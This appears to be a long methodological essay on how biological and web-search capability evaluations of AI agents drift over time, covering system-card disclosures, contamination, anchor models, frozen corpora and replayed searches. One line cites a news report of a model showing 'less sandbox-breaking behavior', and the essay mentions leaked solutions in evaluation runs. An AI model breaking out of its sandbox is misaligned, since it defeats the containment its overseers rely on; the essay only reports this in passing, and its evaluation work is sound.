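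Corrections are easier to use when they come with a changelog like the one for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic (2026) lists the date, the old and new scores, and the reason. A reader who used the old score in a comparison can replace it, but anyone who used o3's 43% has to estimate the corrected score from a bar in a chart.

The restatement also casts doubt on OpenAI's February inference, based on the one-point gap for deep research, that contamination had little effect on the ProtocolQA score. Five months later, OpenAI found enough contamination in o3's runs to correct a published result. Both findings may be right, since contamination rates differ between agents, so an evaluator has to check each new agent for leaks, even if earlier agents showed little contamination on the same test.

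SecureBio had a different problem with two other tests of practical laboratory knowledge. It had chosen ten questions for each, five that o3 usually failed and five controls that o3 and other leading models always got right. During this work, the agent's behaviour appeared to change. It had been carrying out long chains of searches, reasoning and code, but it began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's on the same questions.

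The most likely explanation is a change in the harness, $H$, such as new limits or a fault in the tools. The service may also have sent the requests to another version of the model, which would have changed $M$. Someone testing through a chat window can't tell these two causes apart. The questions stayed the same, and a sudden change in the web wouldn't have made the agent stop searching. Because the low scores reflect a temporary state of the product, they are poor evidence of what the agent could do when it worked normally.

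Control questions are useful because a capable agent that suddenly fails easy questions probably has a fault in its set-up. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the controls on these two tests. SecureBio could see that the answers came too fast, but if the agent had instead cut its searches from ten to three, the testers might have blamed the model for the lower scores. Recording the time and number of steps for each answer would reveal such a change. OpenAI also doesn't state whether SecureBio ran World-Class Biology before or after the answers became too fast. If some of those ten questions came afterwards, the result of four understates the agent's ability.

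### Claude Mythos 5.1 and later models

In September 2026, more than a year after ChatGPT agent, Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, participants in its biological exercises generally had web search and research tools, and used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of the model. Expert reviewers described the model as a very reliable partner for gathering and reviewing literature. The card gives no separate score for this ability, which is close to what an aggregation assessment measures.

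The experts rated how much the model helped them overall on a scale from 0 to 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. A 0 means that the model added nothing to what textbooks or a simple web search provide, and a 1 means that it gave a rudimentary synthesis of the published record. The same help from a model therefore deserves a lower rating if a simple search starts to give people more, for example because someone publishes a good review article or search engines get better at summarising papers. Biologists who had rated both models rated Mythos 5.1 the same as or lower than its predecessor, Mythos 5, but Anthropic doesn't give dates for either set of ratings.

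Anthropic was more careful when it updated its version of an automated virology test to support newer models' reasoning and effort settings. It reported scores for two older models on both the old and updated versions.

| Model | Old version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 0.58 |

The two older models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, swapped places when the test was updated. Against their old scores, Mythos 5.1's 0.58 would have looked slightly worse than Opus 5 and slightly better than Mythos 5. On the updated test, it is better than Opus 5 and worse than Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't consider the shifts meaningful, which seems fair for gaps this small, but readers can judge that for themselves only because Anthropic published both sets of scores.

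The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks, in which it worked through a multi-step biological process. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The first score could easily fall below 0.80 in another run, and Anthropic doesn't state in the card whether the agent could search during these tasks. The result made little difference this time, because Anthropic was already applying the corresponding safeguards as a precaution.

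In the most completely described test, the model has no internet access and predicts whether modified protein shells from a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Anthropic gives the hardware, the 24-hour limit, the two-million-token limit and the number of attempts, but its partner Dyno Therapeutics has not published the sequences. Someone with the model and the data could repeat this test quite closely, but it doesn't measure searching.

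The model version is less clear. Anthropic says in its summary that all the evaluations used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but in its detailed account it attributes several scores to the earlier helpful-only snapshot. An evaluator who relied on the summary could rerun those tests on the wrong snapshot.

Later exercises have also had product problems. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2. According to the card, teams in a harmless 16-hour research exercise reported significant operational issues, which Anthropic linked to particular product interfaces and tool use, not necessarily to the model's ability. Graders also estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. The quoted passages don't establish that both models were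 tested on the same tasks, so harder tasks may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When the safeguards block a biological request to Fable, the older Opus 5 answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An outside evaluator testing Fable could therefore get some answers from another model. Anthropic also recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, so a comparison of the two public versions would reflect changes in both the model and the safeguards.

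### What the cards leave out

The table compares the biology sections of three cards on the points that someone would need to interpret a result at a later date.

| | Deep research (February 2025) | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on or off | Both, compared on most tests | On for the agent in SecureBio's tests; not disclosed for o3 | Generally on in exercises with people; off in one automated test; unclear in others |
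| Search provider | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Run dates | Not disclosed; tests throughout development and before launch | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Blocked sites | Blocking planned; no list | The product blocks some harmful sites; no list, and unclear whether this applied in tests | Not disclosed for biology |
| Older models rerun | Older scores shown; reruns not disclosed | o3 ran ten times on World-Class Biology; dates not disclosed | Two older models scored on the updated virology test |
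| Saved records | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Earlier reports reused in one test; other records not disclosed |

The table doesn't cover the biology sections of the cards for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Argon, or the reports of government institutes, so the gaps it shows may not apply to them. Anthropic states in the executive summary for Opus 5.5 that the model's biological results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1.

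A developer may also have kept information described here as "not disclosed". OpenAI must have had detailed logs of its hacking exercises, because it found the runs with leaked solutions. Anthropic kept eight graded reports from an earlier model and gave them to every model in one condition of a sequence-design test, so that all the models started from the same material. Neither example shows what the companies saved from their biological searches.

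### Reasons to withhold

Developers have good reasons not to publish some of this. A complete record of a successful biological search would give readers the queries, the sources and the finished account, which is the help that the safeguards are meant to prevent. A list of blocked sites could direct readers to useful ones. Publishing the questions and the rubric would let later agents find them. OpenAI similarly says it left details of attacks on its agent out of the card because they could provide a roadmap for future attackers.

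Those reasons don't apply to every gap in the table. A developer could state the dates of a run, that search was on, or that an older model ran in the same week without revealing anything about biology. Naming the search provider also seems fairly harmless, though a developer may have commercial reasons not to.

Developers and outside evaluators already disclose comparable details elsewhere. An appendix to the Mythos 5.1 card contains the blocklist that Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam. According to its contents list, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes the grader's prompt for a general search test. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports that it had access to Opus 5.5 over 10 business days to test the model's use in AI research. METR doesn't give the first and last day, but the length of the period alone helps a reader judge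 how much could have changed during the tests.

Redaction lets a developer disclose more of the sensitive material. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions and covers the company's models and actions up to 15 July 2026. A biology section could likewise give the date of each live search and the number of runs while leaving out the queries. The developer could also state whether it has kept the full records and which outside body may inspect them. An authorised evaluator could then check the old searches without anyone publishing their contents.

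Readers also need to know what result would have changed the decision. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stays below the company's higher biological threshold but asks what kind of higher number would have crossed it. Without an answer, someone who repeats an exercise and gets a somewhat higher score can't tell whether the difference matters for safety.

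## Separating a change in the model from a change in the web

Suppose an old model scores 40% on an aggregation assessment in January, and its successor scores 60% on the same test in July. The web also changed over those six months, so it may account for some of the 20-point gain, though a system card might present all of it as an improvement in the model. To work out how much of the gain comes from the web, an evaluator needs additional scores.

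### Two ways to divide the same gain

Two models and two dates make four combinations. The scores below are invented and assume that the tasks, harness and grader stay the same.

| | January web | July web |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 48% |
| New model | 50% | 60% |

The score rises from 40 to 60 when both the web and the model change. If we change the web first, the old model gains 8 points from the July web, and switching to the new model adds 12. If we change the model first, the new model scores 10 points higher on the January web, then gains another 10 from the July web.

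$$60-40=\underbrace{(48-40)}_{\text{web: } 8}+\underbrace{(60-48)}_{\text{model: } 12}=\underbrace{(50-40)}_{\text{model: } 10}+\underbrace{(60-50)}_{\text{web: } 10}$$

The two splits differ because the new model gains 10 points from the July web and the old model gains only 8. This 2-point difference is the interaction between model and web. It might come from a paper published in March under a specialist term that only the new model searches for. Finding that paper requires both the new model and the newer web, so the calculation credits the points to whichever change comes second.

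Averaging the two splits gives 11 points for the model and 9 for the web, but choosing the split that fits the question is usually better. A developer deciding in July whether to release the new model needs the 12-point figure, because users could otherwise run the old model on the July web. A government that wants to know how much more a user can obtain than in January needs the full 20-point change. The 8 points also matter for safety, because a model already on the market became that much more capable without a new release.

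The size of the interaction also depends on whether scores are compared in points or as ratios. Both models score 1.2 times as high on the July web, and the new model scores 1.25 times as high as the old one on both dates, so there is no interaction in the ratios. Points make sense if every task matters equally. Ratios may describe the process better if a page has to pass several steps before the agent uses it, because the chances at each step multiply. An interaction of 2 points is therefore weak evidence that the two models respond differently to the web.

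### What rerunning the old model reveals

In July the evaluator has two of the four scores, the old model's 40% and the new model's 60%. They can get the 48% by running the old model again. They can get the 50% only if someone stored the January web, because the new model didn't exist in January.

An anchor model is an old model that an evaluator runs again beside a new one, so that both search the same web. In the example, it shows that the new model is 12 points better in July and that changes in the web raised the old model's score by 8 points. It doesn't show how the new model would have done in January. If that missing score were 41% instead of 50%, the new model would have been only one point better than the old one on the January web, and 19 of the 20 points would have depended on the July web. The evaluator couldn't tell these two cases apart, because the three scores that can be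 measured would be the same in both.

A second anchor makes the missing score easier to guess. If a weak old model gained 6 points between January and July and a stronger one gained 8, a still stronger model could plausibly have gained about 10. This extrapolates from only two cases, but it is better than assuming that every model gains equally. An anchor's score also needs room to rise and fall. A model that fails every task on both dates will show no change, even if the web has become much more useful to better models.

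If the provider has retired the old model, the evaluator can't measure the 48%, and the 20-point gain could come entirely from the model or entirely from the web. Another old model can take its place only if someone also ran it in January. That would show how changes in the web affected the substitute's score, but the retired model's score may have changed differently. It is sensible to include a model with public weights in every round of tests, since no provider can withdraw the evaluator's saved copies.

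Losing the search tool, as users of the Bing Search APIs did in 2025, is less serious. The evaluator can connect both models to the new tool in July, and the 12-point gap between them is still a fair measure of their difference on that date. But the old model's 8-point gain now reflects both the change in the web and the change of tool. Commercial agents with built-in search are harder to use as anchors, because the provider may change the tool without telling anyone.

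The tasks may also change between the two dates. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of search agents on live websites, commits its maintainers to updating or replacing a task when website changes make it much easier, harder or impossible. These revisions keep the test usable, but they could also explain a difference between January and July. The evaluator has to run the anchor on the revised tasks too, or compare only the tasks that stayed the same.

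### Two comparisons in TaxoBench

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models find and organise research papers. It uses 72 published surveys of research on language models and 3,815 papers the surveys cite. In one part of the test, a model receives the papers and sorts them into a hierarchy of categories. In the other, an agent receives a topic and has to find the papers on the web before sorting them.

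For the sorting task, the team compared two generations of models using the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% when a model groups the papers exactly as the experts did and averages 0 for random groupings. The best score was 3.68 points higher in the newer generation. Both generations had the same papers and neither had to search, so a change in the web can't explain the gain, though chance might explain part of it. On another measure, which compares the chain of categories above each paper with the experts' chain, scores changed by only 0.87 points.

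The results for finding papers are harder to interpret because the agents, the date and the description of the topic all changed between the main test and a later one. Of the seven agents in the main test, OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 20.92% of the papers that the experts cited. In the later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.14%. Zhang and colleagues report that the newer agents found more of the cited papers mainly by listing more papers overall. They also listed more irrelevant papers, and the best F1 score, which accounts for both the cited papers found and the irrelevant ones listed, fell from 24.41% to 19.74%.

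These figures don't show whether the web had made the papers easier to find. Only papers older than each survey count, so new research can't raise the score directly, but newer pages may link to the old papers. The survey is one such page because it lists them as references, and agents retrieved it in 119 of 504 runs in the main test. To separate the effect of changing the agents from the effects of changes in the web and the description, an evaluator would run o3 as an anchor alongside the newer agents, with the same new description.

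### How LongEval measures change

Search engine researchers can fill all four cells because they store successive copies of the collections they search. LongEval is an annual competition on this problem at CLEF, a conference on evaluating search systems. Teams build their systems with early data, and the organisers score the unchanged systems on later copies.

*LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes two search tasks. One uses monthly copies of web pages and queries from the French search engine Qwant, with test months from March to August 2023. The other uses scientific papers from CORE, a large collection of open-access research. In both, users' clicks determine which documents count as relevant. The main score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The systems return one ranked list for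 each query, so the results apply to the search step and not to a whole agent.

Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2024), in *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation*, adapt two measures that compare a system with a fixed reference system, the pivot, which plays the same part as an anchor model. They use them beside a simpler measure from the competition that has no pivot. Write $M(S)$ for the system's average score on the earlier collection, $M(P)$ for the pivot's, and $M'$ for scores on the later collection:

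$$\text{Result delta}=\frac{M(S)-M'(S)}{M(S)}$$

$$\Delta\text{RI}=\frac{M(S)-M(P)}{M(P)}-\frac{M'(S)-M'(P)}{M'(P)}$$

$$\text{Effect ratio}=\frac{M'(S)-M'(P)}{M(S)-M(P)}$$

The table applies them to the invented scores above, with the old model as the pivot.

| Measure | What it compares | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result delta | The new model's scores on the two dates | −0.20 | The score rose by a fifth (negative values are improvements) |
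| ΔRI | The lead over the old model, as a share of the old model's score | 0 | The lead stayed at 25% |
| Effect ratio | The July lead divided by the January lead | 1.2 | The lead grew from 10 points to 12 |

ΔRI and the effect ratio disagree for the same reason that the interaction disappeared when we used ratios.

Keller and colleagues' data show why a pivot is useful. Between June and September 2022, the score of one system, monoT5, stayed at 0.337 on a measure that allows for incomplete relevance judgements, so its result delta was zero. But the score of the pivot, a standard keyword-matching method called BM25, rose from 0.314 to 0.324. The effect ratio was 0.55, which means monoT5 had lost almost half of its lead over BM25. The later collection had apparently become easier for BM25 but not for monoT5, and monoT5's score alone did not show this.

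The interaction can also be far larger than 2 points out of 20. In the 2025 web task, one system boosted pages that had been relevant to the same query in earlier months.

| | March 2023 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.254 |
| System using earlier relevance data | 0.529 | 0.374 |

The score rises by 0.092 from BM25 in March to the other system in August, but the gain we attribute to the system depends on the order of the calculation. If we change the collection first, the system accounts for a gain of 0.120 and the collection for a loss of 0.028. If we change the system first, its gain more than doubles to 0.247, and the loss from the collection grows to 0.155.

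Much of this is probably due to the age of the relevance data, which ended in February and were six months old by August. An agent that relies heavily on what its model learned in training might get worse in a similar way. Cancellieri and colleagues still single out this system as stable, because its position relative to the other systems changed little once they had standardised the scores. "Stable" can therefore mean different things, and evaluators should state which measure they used.

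Both teams' tests also differed between dates. Users send different queries each month, so Keller and colleagues kept only the 124 queries that appeared in all three of their collections. In the 2025 competition, BM25 returned nothing for up to 73 queries, and the organisers removed those before comparing other systems with it. An evaluator whose anchor refuses or crashes on some tasks would also have to remove those tasks and compare systems only on the rest.

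The effect ratio is misleading when a system and the pivot start with almost equal scores. One 2025 system scored 0.283 in March, about the same as BM25, the pivot, and had fallen well behind it by August. Its effect ratio was 24, which looks like an enormous gain. The ratio was this large because it divides by the March difference between the two scores, which was close to zero. If a new agent barely beats the pivot, it is safer to report the difference in points.

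The 2026 competition includes a task that is closer to aggregation. According to *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), each system receives a question with ten scientific documents that the organisers have retrieved, and writes an answer that cites them. Because every system starts from the same documents, differences between the systems' answers can't come from the search.

### How many dates and how many runs

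The old model's rise from 40% to 48% could also be chance, since an agent's score varies from run to run and from day to day. If an evaluator tests on $D$ dates with $R$ runs on each, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{date}}^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{D R}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{date}}$ is the standard deviation between dates and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the standard deviation between runs on one date. Suppose these are 4 and 6 points. The table compares four ways to use 16 runs.

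| Plan | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 runs on one date | 16 + 2.25 = 18.25 | 4.3 points |
| 8 runs on each of 2 dates | 8 + 2.25 = 10.25 | 3.2 points |
| 4 runs on each of 4 dates | 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 | 2.5 points |
| 1 run on each of 16 dates | 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 | 1.8 points |

Every plan has the same number of runs, but spreading them over more dates makes the average more precise. More runs on a single date help little, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 4 points.

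The formula assumes that the dates vary independently around a steady average and that runs on the same date are independent. Four consecutive days wouldn't be independent, because the index hardly changes overnight. If the effects of any two dates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for four runs on each of four dates rises from 2.5 to 3.5 points. A trend would violate the assumption of a steady average. If new papers raise the score every month, an average over four months will be lower than the agent's current score, which is probably the one that matters for a safety decision.

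An evaluator can estimate the two standard deviations from the test itself. Suppose they do four runs on each date, the runs within a date have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the averages for the dates have a standard deviation of 5. Chance variation between runs contributes 36/4 = 9 to the variance of those averages. Subtracting this from the total variance of 25 leaves 16, so the standard deviation between dates is 4. With only a few dates the estimate is rough, but using it is better than leaving the variation between dates out of the error bars.

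*TimeWarp* argues that repeated testing on the live web is essentially impractical, because meaningful changes take a long time and the correct answers may change as well. It also predicts that websites will put up more barriers to automated visitors. These objections are strong for researchers studying how agents cope with years of website redesigns, but weaker for a developer who is already testing a model for several weeks before release. Splitting 16 runs over four dates in those weeks takes some extra organisation but no extra runs, though dates so close together may not be fully independent.

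### Testing every model in one short window

Comparing models needs a different plan, because a change that affects all of them equally doesn't alter the difference between their scores. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, therefore advise running all the agents in a comparison within one short, continuous period. Their test, DiscoBench, has 211 questions and measures whether search agents ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request. All searches go through Tavily, a commercial service that doesn't disclose its index, its ranking method or how often it updates them. Tao and colleagues treat a score as an average over Tavily's changing states, not as a fixed property of the model. They also recommend saving the raw search results where possible.

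The standard deviations from the last example show how much more reliable a comparison is when both models are tested on the same date. Suppose models A and B each complete 16 runs. If they are tested on the same date and the date shifts both scores equally, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.1 points. If they are tested on different dates, the standard error is 6.0 points. If A is really 3 points better and the errors follow a normal distribution, B will score higher about 8% of the time when the dates match and 31% of the time when they differ.

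Keeping to a short window is not always easy. In the DiscoBench experiments, providers' limits allowed only five simultaneous requests to the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, compared with 300 for the others. Tao and colleagues state that this affected how long the tests took but not whether answers were correct. On a live web, however, the length of a test can affect correctness, because a model that needs several more days will search a slightly different web. Evaluators can reduce the problem by giving each task to all the models at about the same time, instead of finishing one model before starting the next.

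A short window gives a ranking for only one date. If one model gains more than another from that week's web, extra runs in the same week will measure this advantage more precisely but won't show that it is temporary. Suppose the true gap between two models varies from date to date with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the average gap is then 3.7 points if each model is run 16 times in one window, but 2.6 points if each model's 16 runs are split evenly across four windows.

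Tao and colleagues are less worried about the date because the correct answers to their questions never change. The facts also appear in well-established public sources, so any reasonably complete index should return at least one of those sources. The date is a greater concern for aggregation assessments because their rubrics can go out of date.

### Whether rankings survive

Evaluators sometimes defend live tests by arguing that rankings stay the same even when scores drift, and some evidence supports this. The three agents that *EverydayBench* ran twice, 30 days apart, kept their order by average score. In the LongEval web task, all but one of the systems scored lower in August 2023 than in March, some by about a third, yet the two rankings were very similar. Their Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.893, which means that about 95% of the pairs of systems kept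 their order, assuming no ties.

Most of those pairs had very different scores. March scores ranged from 0.034 to 0.546, and only a very large change would reverse the order of systems that far apart. But among the three best systems, a different one led in each month below.

| System | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| "run1" from team RACOON | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 |
| System using earlier relevance data | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 |
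| System from team RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 |

By August the top three systems were in the reverse of their March order. Cancellieri and colleagues call the top of the ranking relatively stable, which is fair in that the same three systems stayed there. But a safety assessment usually compares a few strong models with similar scores, so it resembles a comparison of these three systems more than the full ranking.

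Rankings in the scientific task were much less stable. Kendall's tau between the rankings on a collection from late 2024 and one from January 2025 was only 0.500. The two systems that tied for first on the earlier collection came seventh and eighth on the later one, and the three new leaders had previously been fifth to seventh. This task is more relevant to biology, but the low tau probably exaggerates the effect of time. The earlier test had only 99 queries, which made its ranking less certain, and the later test used a different set of 492. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) reports that the 2026 competition scores systems on three collections. This should make it easier to tell lasting changes from noise.

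A change in the web can also change rankings when models depend on search to different degrees. With search, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 43.1% and 40.8% on DiscoBench. Without it, they scored 2.4% and 19.9%. Removing search is more drastic than any ordinary change in the web, but the result suggests that a new paywall or many newly blocked pages would lower Doubao's score more than Gemini's. New questions can have a similar effect, as *LiveBrowseComp* found when it used questions about recent facts instead of ones that models could partly answer from memory.

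Rankings may also be less stable in a typical comparison of commercial agents than in the studies that found them stable. All the LongEval systems search the same stored collection, and the three *EverydayBench* agents share a harness. Agents from different companies may use different search providers. If one provider drops a large archive from its index, only the agents that use that provider lose points, and running all the agents on the same day doesn't remove that difference.

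A safety decision that depends on a threshold can change with the web even when the ranking of models doesn't. In the four-cell example, the new model beats the old one on both dates, but it scores 50% on the January web and 60% on the July web. If extra safeguards apply from 55%, the new model would need them only on the July web.

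## Frozen corpora, recorded searches and date filters

To find out how a model from July would have done on the web as it was in January, an evaluator needs a copy of that web or something close to it. They can collect a frozen corpus in January and use it instead of the live web in later tests. They can also record the searches and results from one run and give those results to later agents. The easiest option is to search the live web in July with a date filter, which is meant to exclude pages published after January.

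| Method | What stays the same | What can still differ or go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen corpus | Documents, index and ranking | Newer models remember more; pages the builder missed are missing for every agent |
| Recorded searches | The results of each recorded query | A new agent sends queries that aren't in the record |
| Date filter | Nothing for certain | Old pages contain later edits; recorded dates are wrong; ranking and access are today's |

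### Freezing the documents

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a frozen corpus for BrowseComp. The original 1,266 questions come with short answers but no supporting pages, so the team first had to find the pages. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and told it to search for a page that supported each clue. The model returned nothing usable for 124 questions, and for another 137 the team couldn't download at least one page. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They marked the passage that justified each clue, and when evidence was missing they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Of the questions they checked, 830 passed.

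A corpus with only the right pages would make searching trivial, so the team added distractors. They used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to Google and saved up to 100 results per query. After removing duplicates, they had a corpus of 100,195 documents. An average question has 6.1 supporting documents and 76 distractors.

The 436 questions that dropped out, about a third of the set, are not a random sample. Some dropped out because a page wouldn't download, and agents searching the live web have trouble with such pages too. The frozen version therefore probably understates how often access problems stop an agent.

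Freezing the documents also lets the evaluator choose the search engine. Chen and colleagues ran the same models over the same documents with two engines, BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25 matches keywords, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B turns queries and documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and returns the closest matches. It can therefore find a passage that uses different words from the query.

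| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

A ranking on a frozen corpus holds only for the search engine used, much as a live ranking holds only for its date. Switching to a better search engine, with no other change, raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and also changed the order of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of GPT-4.1 and both Claude models with keyword search, but behind all three with the better engine. With 830 questions, its 3.5-point lead over Opus 4 with keyword search might be luck, but luck is a poor explanation for its 7.5-point deficit with the better engine.

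In another condition, the team skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its failures in the ordinary test came from not finding the documents. An aggregation assessment could use the same comparison to distinguish failures to find papers from failures to combine them. The comparison is harder to make on the live web, where nobody has a complete list of the relevant papers.

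A hundred thousand documents is very little compared with the web, so the team tested whether size mattered by adding general web pages until the corpus held 9.77 million documents. They call this a tenfold increase, but by their own counts it is almost a hundredfold. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better engine and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. Chen and colleagues conclude that the small corpus is sufficient because the better engine stayed ahead, although its lead shrank from about 7 points to under 2. They tried the larger corpus with only two weak models, so we don't know how much accuracy GPT-5 would have lost.

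Later teams can reuse the same documents and indexes. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports experiments on all 830 questions using the published documents and the indexes for both engines, as well as tests on the live web.

### Larger snapshots and where the questions come from

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) uses existing crawls of the web. Its two collections contain about 87 million English pages from 2022 and over 180 million from December 2024. Agents search them through an interface that works like a commercial search service but keeps its rankings stable. A second function returns each page as the crawler saved it, so a grader can check a citation against the text the agent read, even if the live page has since changed. This would remove the kind of drift that *EverydayBench* found when its grader reopened live pages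 a month later.

A large collection can still cover biology poorly. The 2022 collection consists of the most visited pages, such as Wikipedia and large news sites, and may well lack a methods paper with a few hundred readers. Ning and colleagues report that research systems did about as well with their interface as with commercial search. However, their questions come from a dataset of Bing queries for which people had clicked on several pages in the same 2022 crawl, so the collection was bound to suit those questions.

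The overlap is even stronger in *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which generated 144 research tasks and 44,102 rubric points from links between Wikipedia articles. Seven models worked from a copy of English Wikipedia dated July 2026, while nine commercial set-ups used their own search. One model, Qwen3.8 Max, was in both groups, and its overall coverage was 47.9% with the Wikipedia copy and 36.5% with its own search.

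The agent scored 11 points higher with the smaller library, probably because every rubric point came from Wikipedia and an agent that can read nothing else wastes no effort on other sites. The agents limited to Wikipedia and those with built-in search also used different research software, which may explain part of the gap and makes comparisons of agents across the two groups unreliable. On the Wikipedia copy, Qwen3.8 Max finished just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with built-in search (47.8%), but it came last among the six models that used built-in search.

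Freezing a corpus also does not change what models learned in training. FutureSearch, a company that builds research and forecasting agents, tests forecasts against a stored copy of the web. The questions date from late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5 has a training cutoff of May 2026. The company therefore checked whether the model already knew the outcomes. In one check, it asked the model about five events from that May, and the model got all five wrong. None of the checks found leaked outcomes, but FutureSearch couldn't rule out that fresher knowledge had helped the model target its searches, even though the documents were fixed.

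### Replaying recorded searches

Recording searches takes less work than building a corpus. While an agent runs, the harness saves each query with its list of results, and each page's address with its text. When a later agent sends the same query, the harness returns the saved results in the same order.

Replaying recorded searches works only if the later agent sends the same queries. Suppose the recorded agent searched for a fast way to count pollen in honey. A newer agent knows the specialist term and searches for rapid methods in melissopalynology. On the live web, that query would bring up the best paper. In the replay, it returns an empty list because the recording doesn't include it, so the newer agent loses points even though its query was better.

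Long runs make misses very likely. If each query has a chance $m$ of being in the record, independently of the others, a run with $K$ searches never misses with probability

$$P(\text{no miss}) = m^K$$

For $m = 0.9$, this chance is 39% with 9 searches and 10% with 22, the lowest and highest average numbers of searches among the models in *LongSearchEval*. The real chance may be lower, since one miss changes the information the agent has and therefore what it searches for next.

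When an agent makes a query that isn't in the recording, the evaluator has to decide what to return. An empty list understates what the new agent can do. Returning the results of the most similar recorded query keeps the run going but hides differences in how well agents search, because a good query and a mediocre one can return the same pages. Sending the query to the live web gives realistic results, but the agent is then no longer searching a fixed web. Whichever rule is used, readers need to know the share of queries that were missing from the recording, because a score of 45% means much less if 40% were missing than if 2% were. Recording several different agents covers more queries, but it can't supply those that only a future model would write.

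Replaying recorded searches is more useful when the agent doesn't choose the queries. An evaluator can then give two models the same saved pages and compare the accounts they write.

### Stored pages with a live ranking

RetroSearch, a tool from FutureSearch, avoids most of these misses because it can accept any query. As *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes, the tool sends the agent's query to Google and looks up each hit in a store of saved pages, with a public web archive as a fallback. It drops hits with no saved copy, and a language model writes new snippets from the saved text of the rest. The agent gets the results in Google's usual format. The team filled the store by running many searches around each task when they wrote it. The store holds 10,000 to 100,000 pages per task, according to *Deep Research Bench Leaderboard* (Bosse, 2025).

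Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes the result as a consistent environment for testing models over time. The text of the pages stays the same, but Google still ranks them on the day of the run, so the agent won't see a stored paper that has dropped out of Google's results for a query. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the live order may influence agents. They assume the effect is minimal but haven't measured it.

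One study compared stored pages with the live web. Eleven model set-ups attempted 89 research tasks twice in each setting, all within two months. The scoring scale runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Live web | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
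| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Nine of the 11 scored lower on stored pages, and the average loss across all 11 was about 0.03. Some of that loss is chance, and some may come from pages the crawl missed. The order changed little. Of the 55 possible pairs, 49 kept their order, five reversed and one tied. Bosse and colleagues conclude that the two settings produce comparable relative rankings, which seems right. But a safety threshold applies to the score itself, which was usually too low on stored pages.

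Missing pages can also make a task easier. Bosse and colleagues point out that a test's builder can store the pages that lead to the right answer but can't foresee every wrong turn. An agent searching stored pages therefore meets fewer misleading sources than one searching the live web, and it never runs into a site that blocks it. But a more capable agent might try an approach for which nobody had stored any pages, and the test would then miss the ability it should detect.

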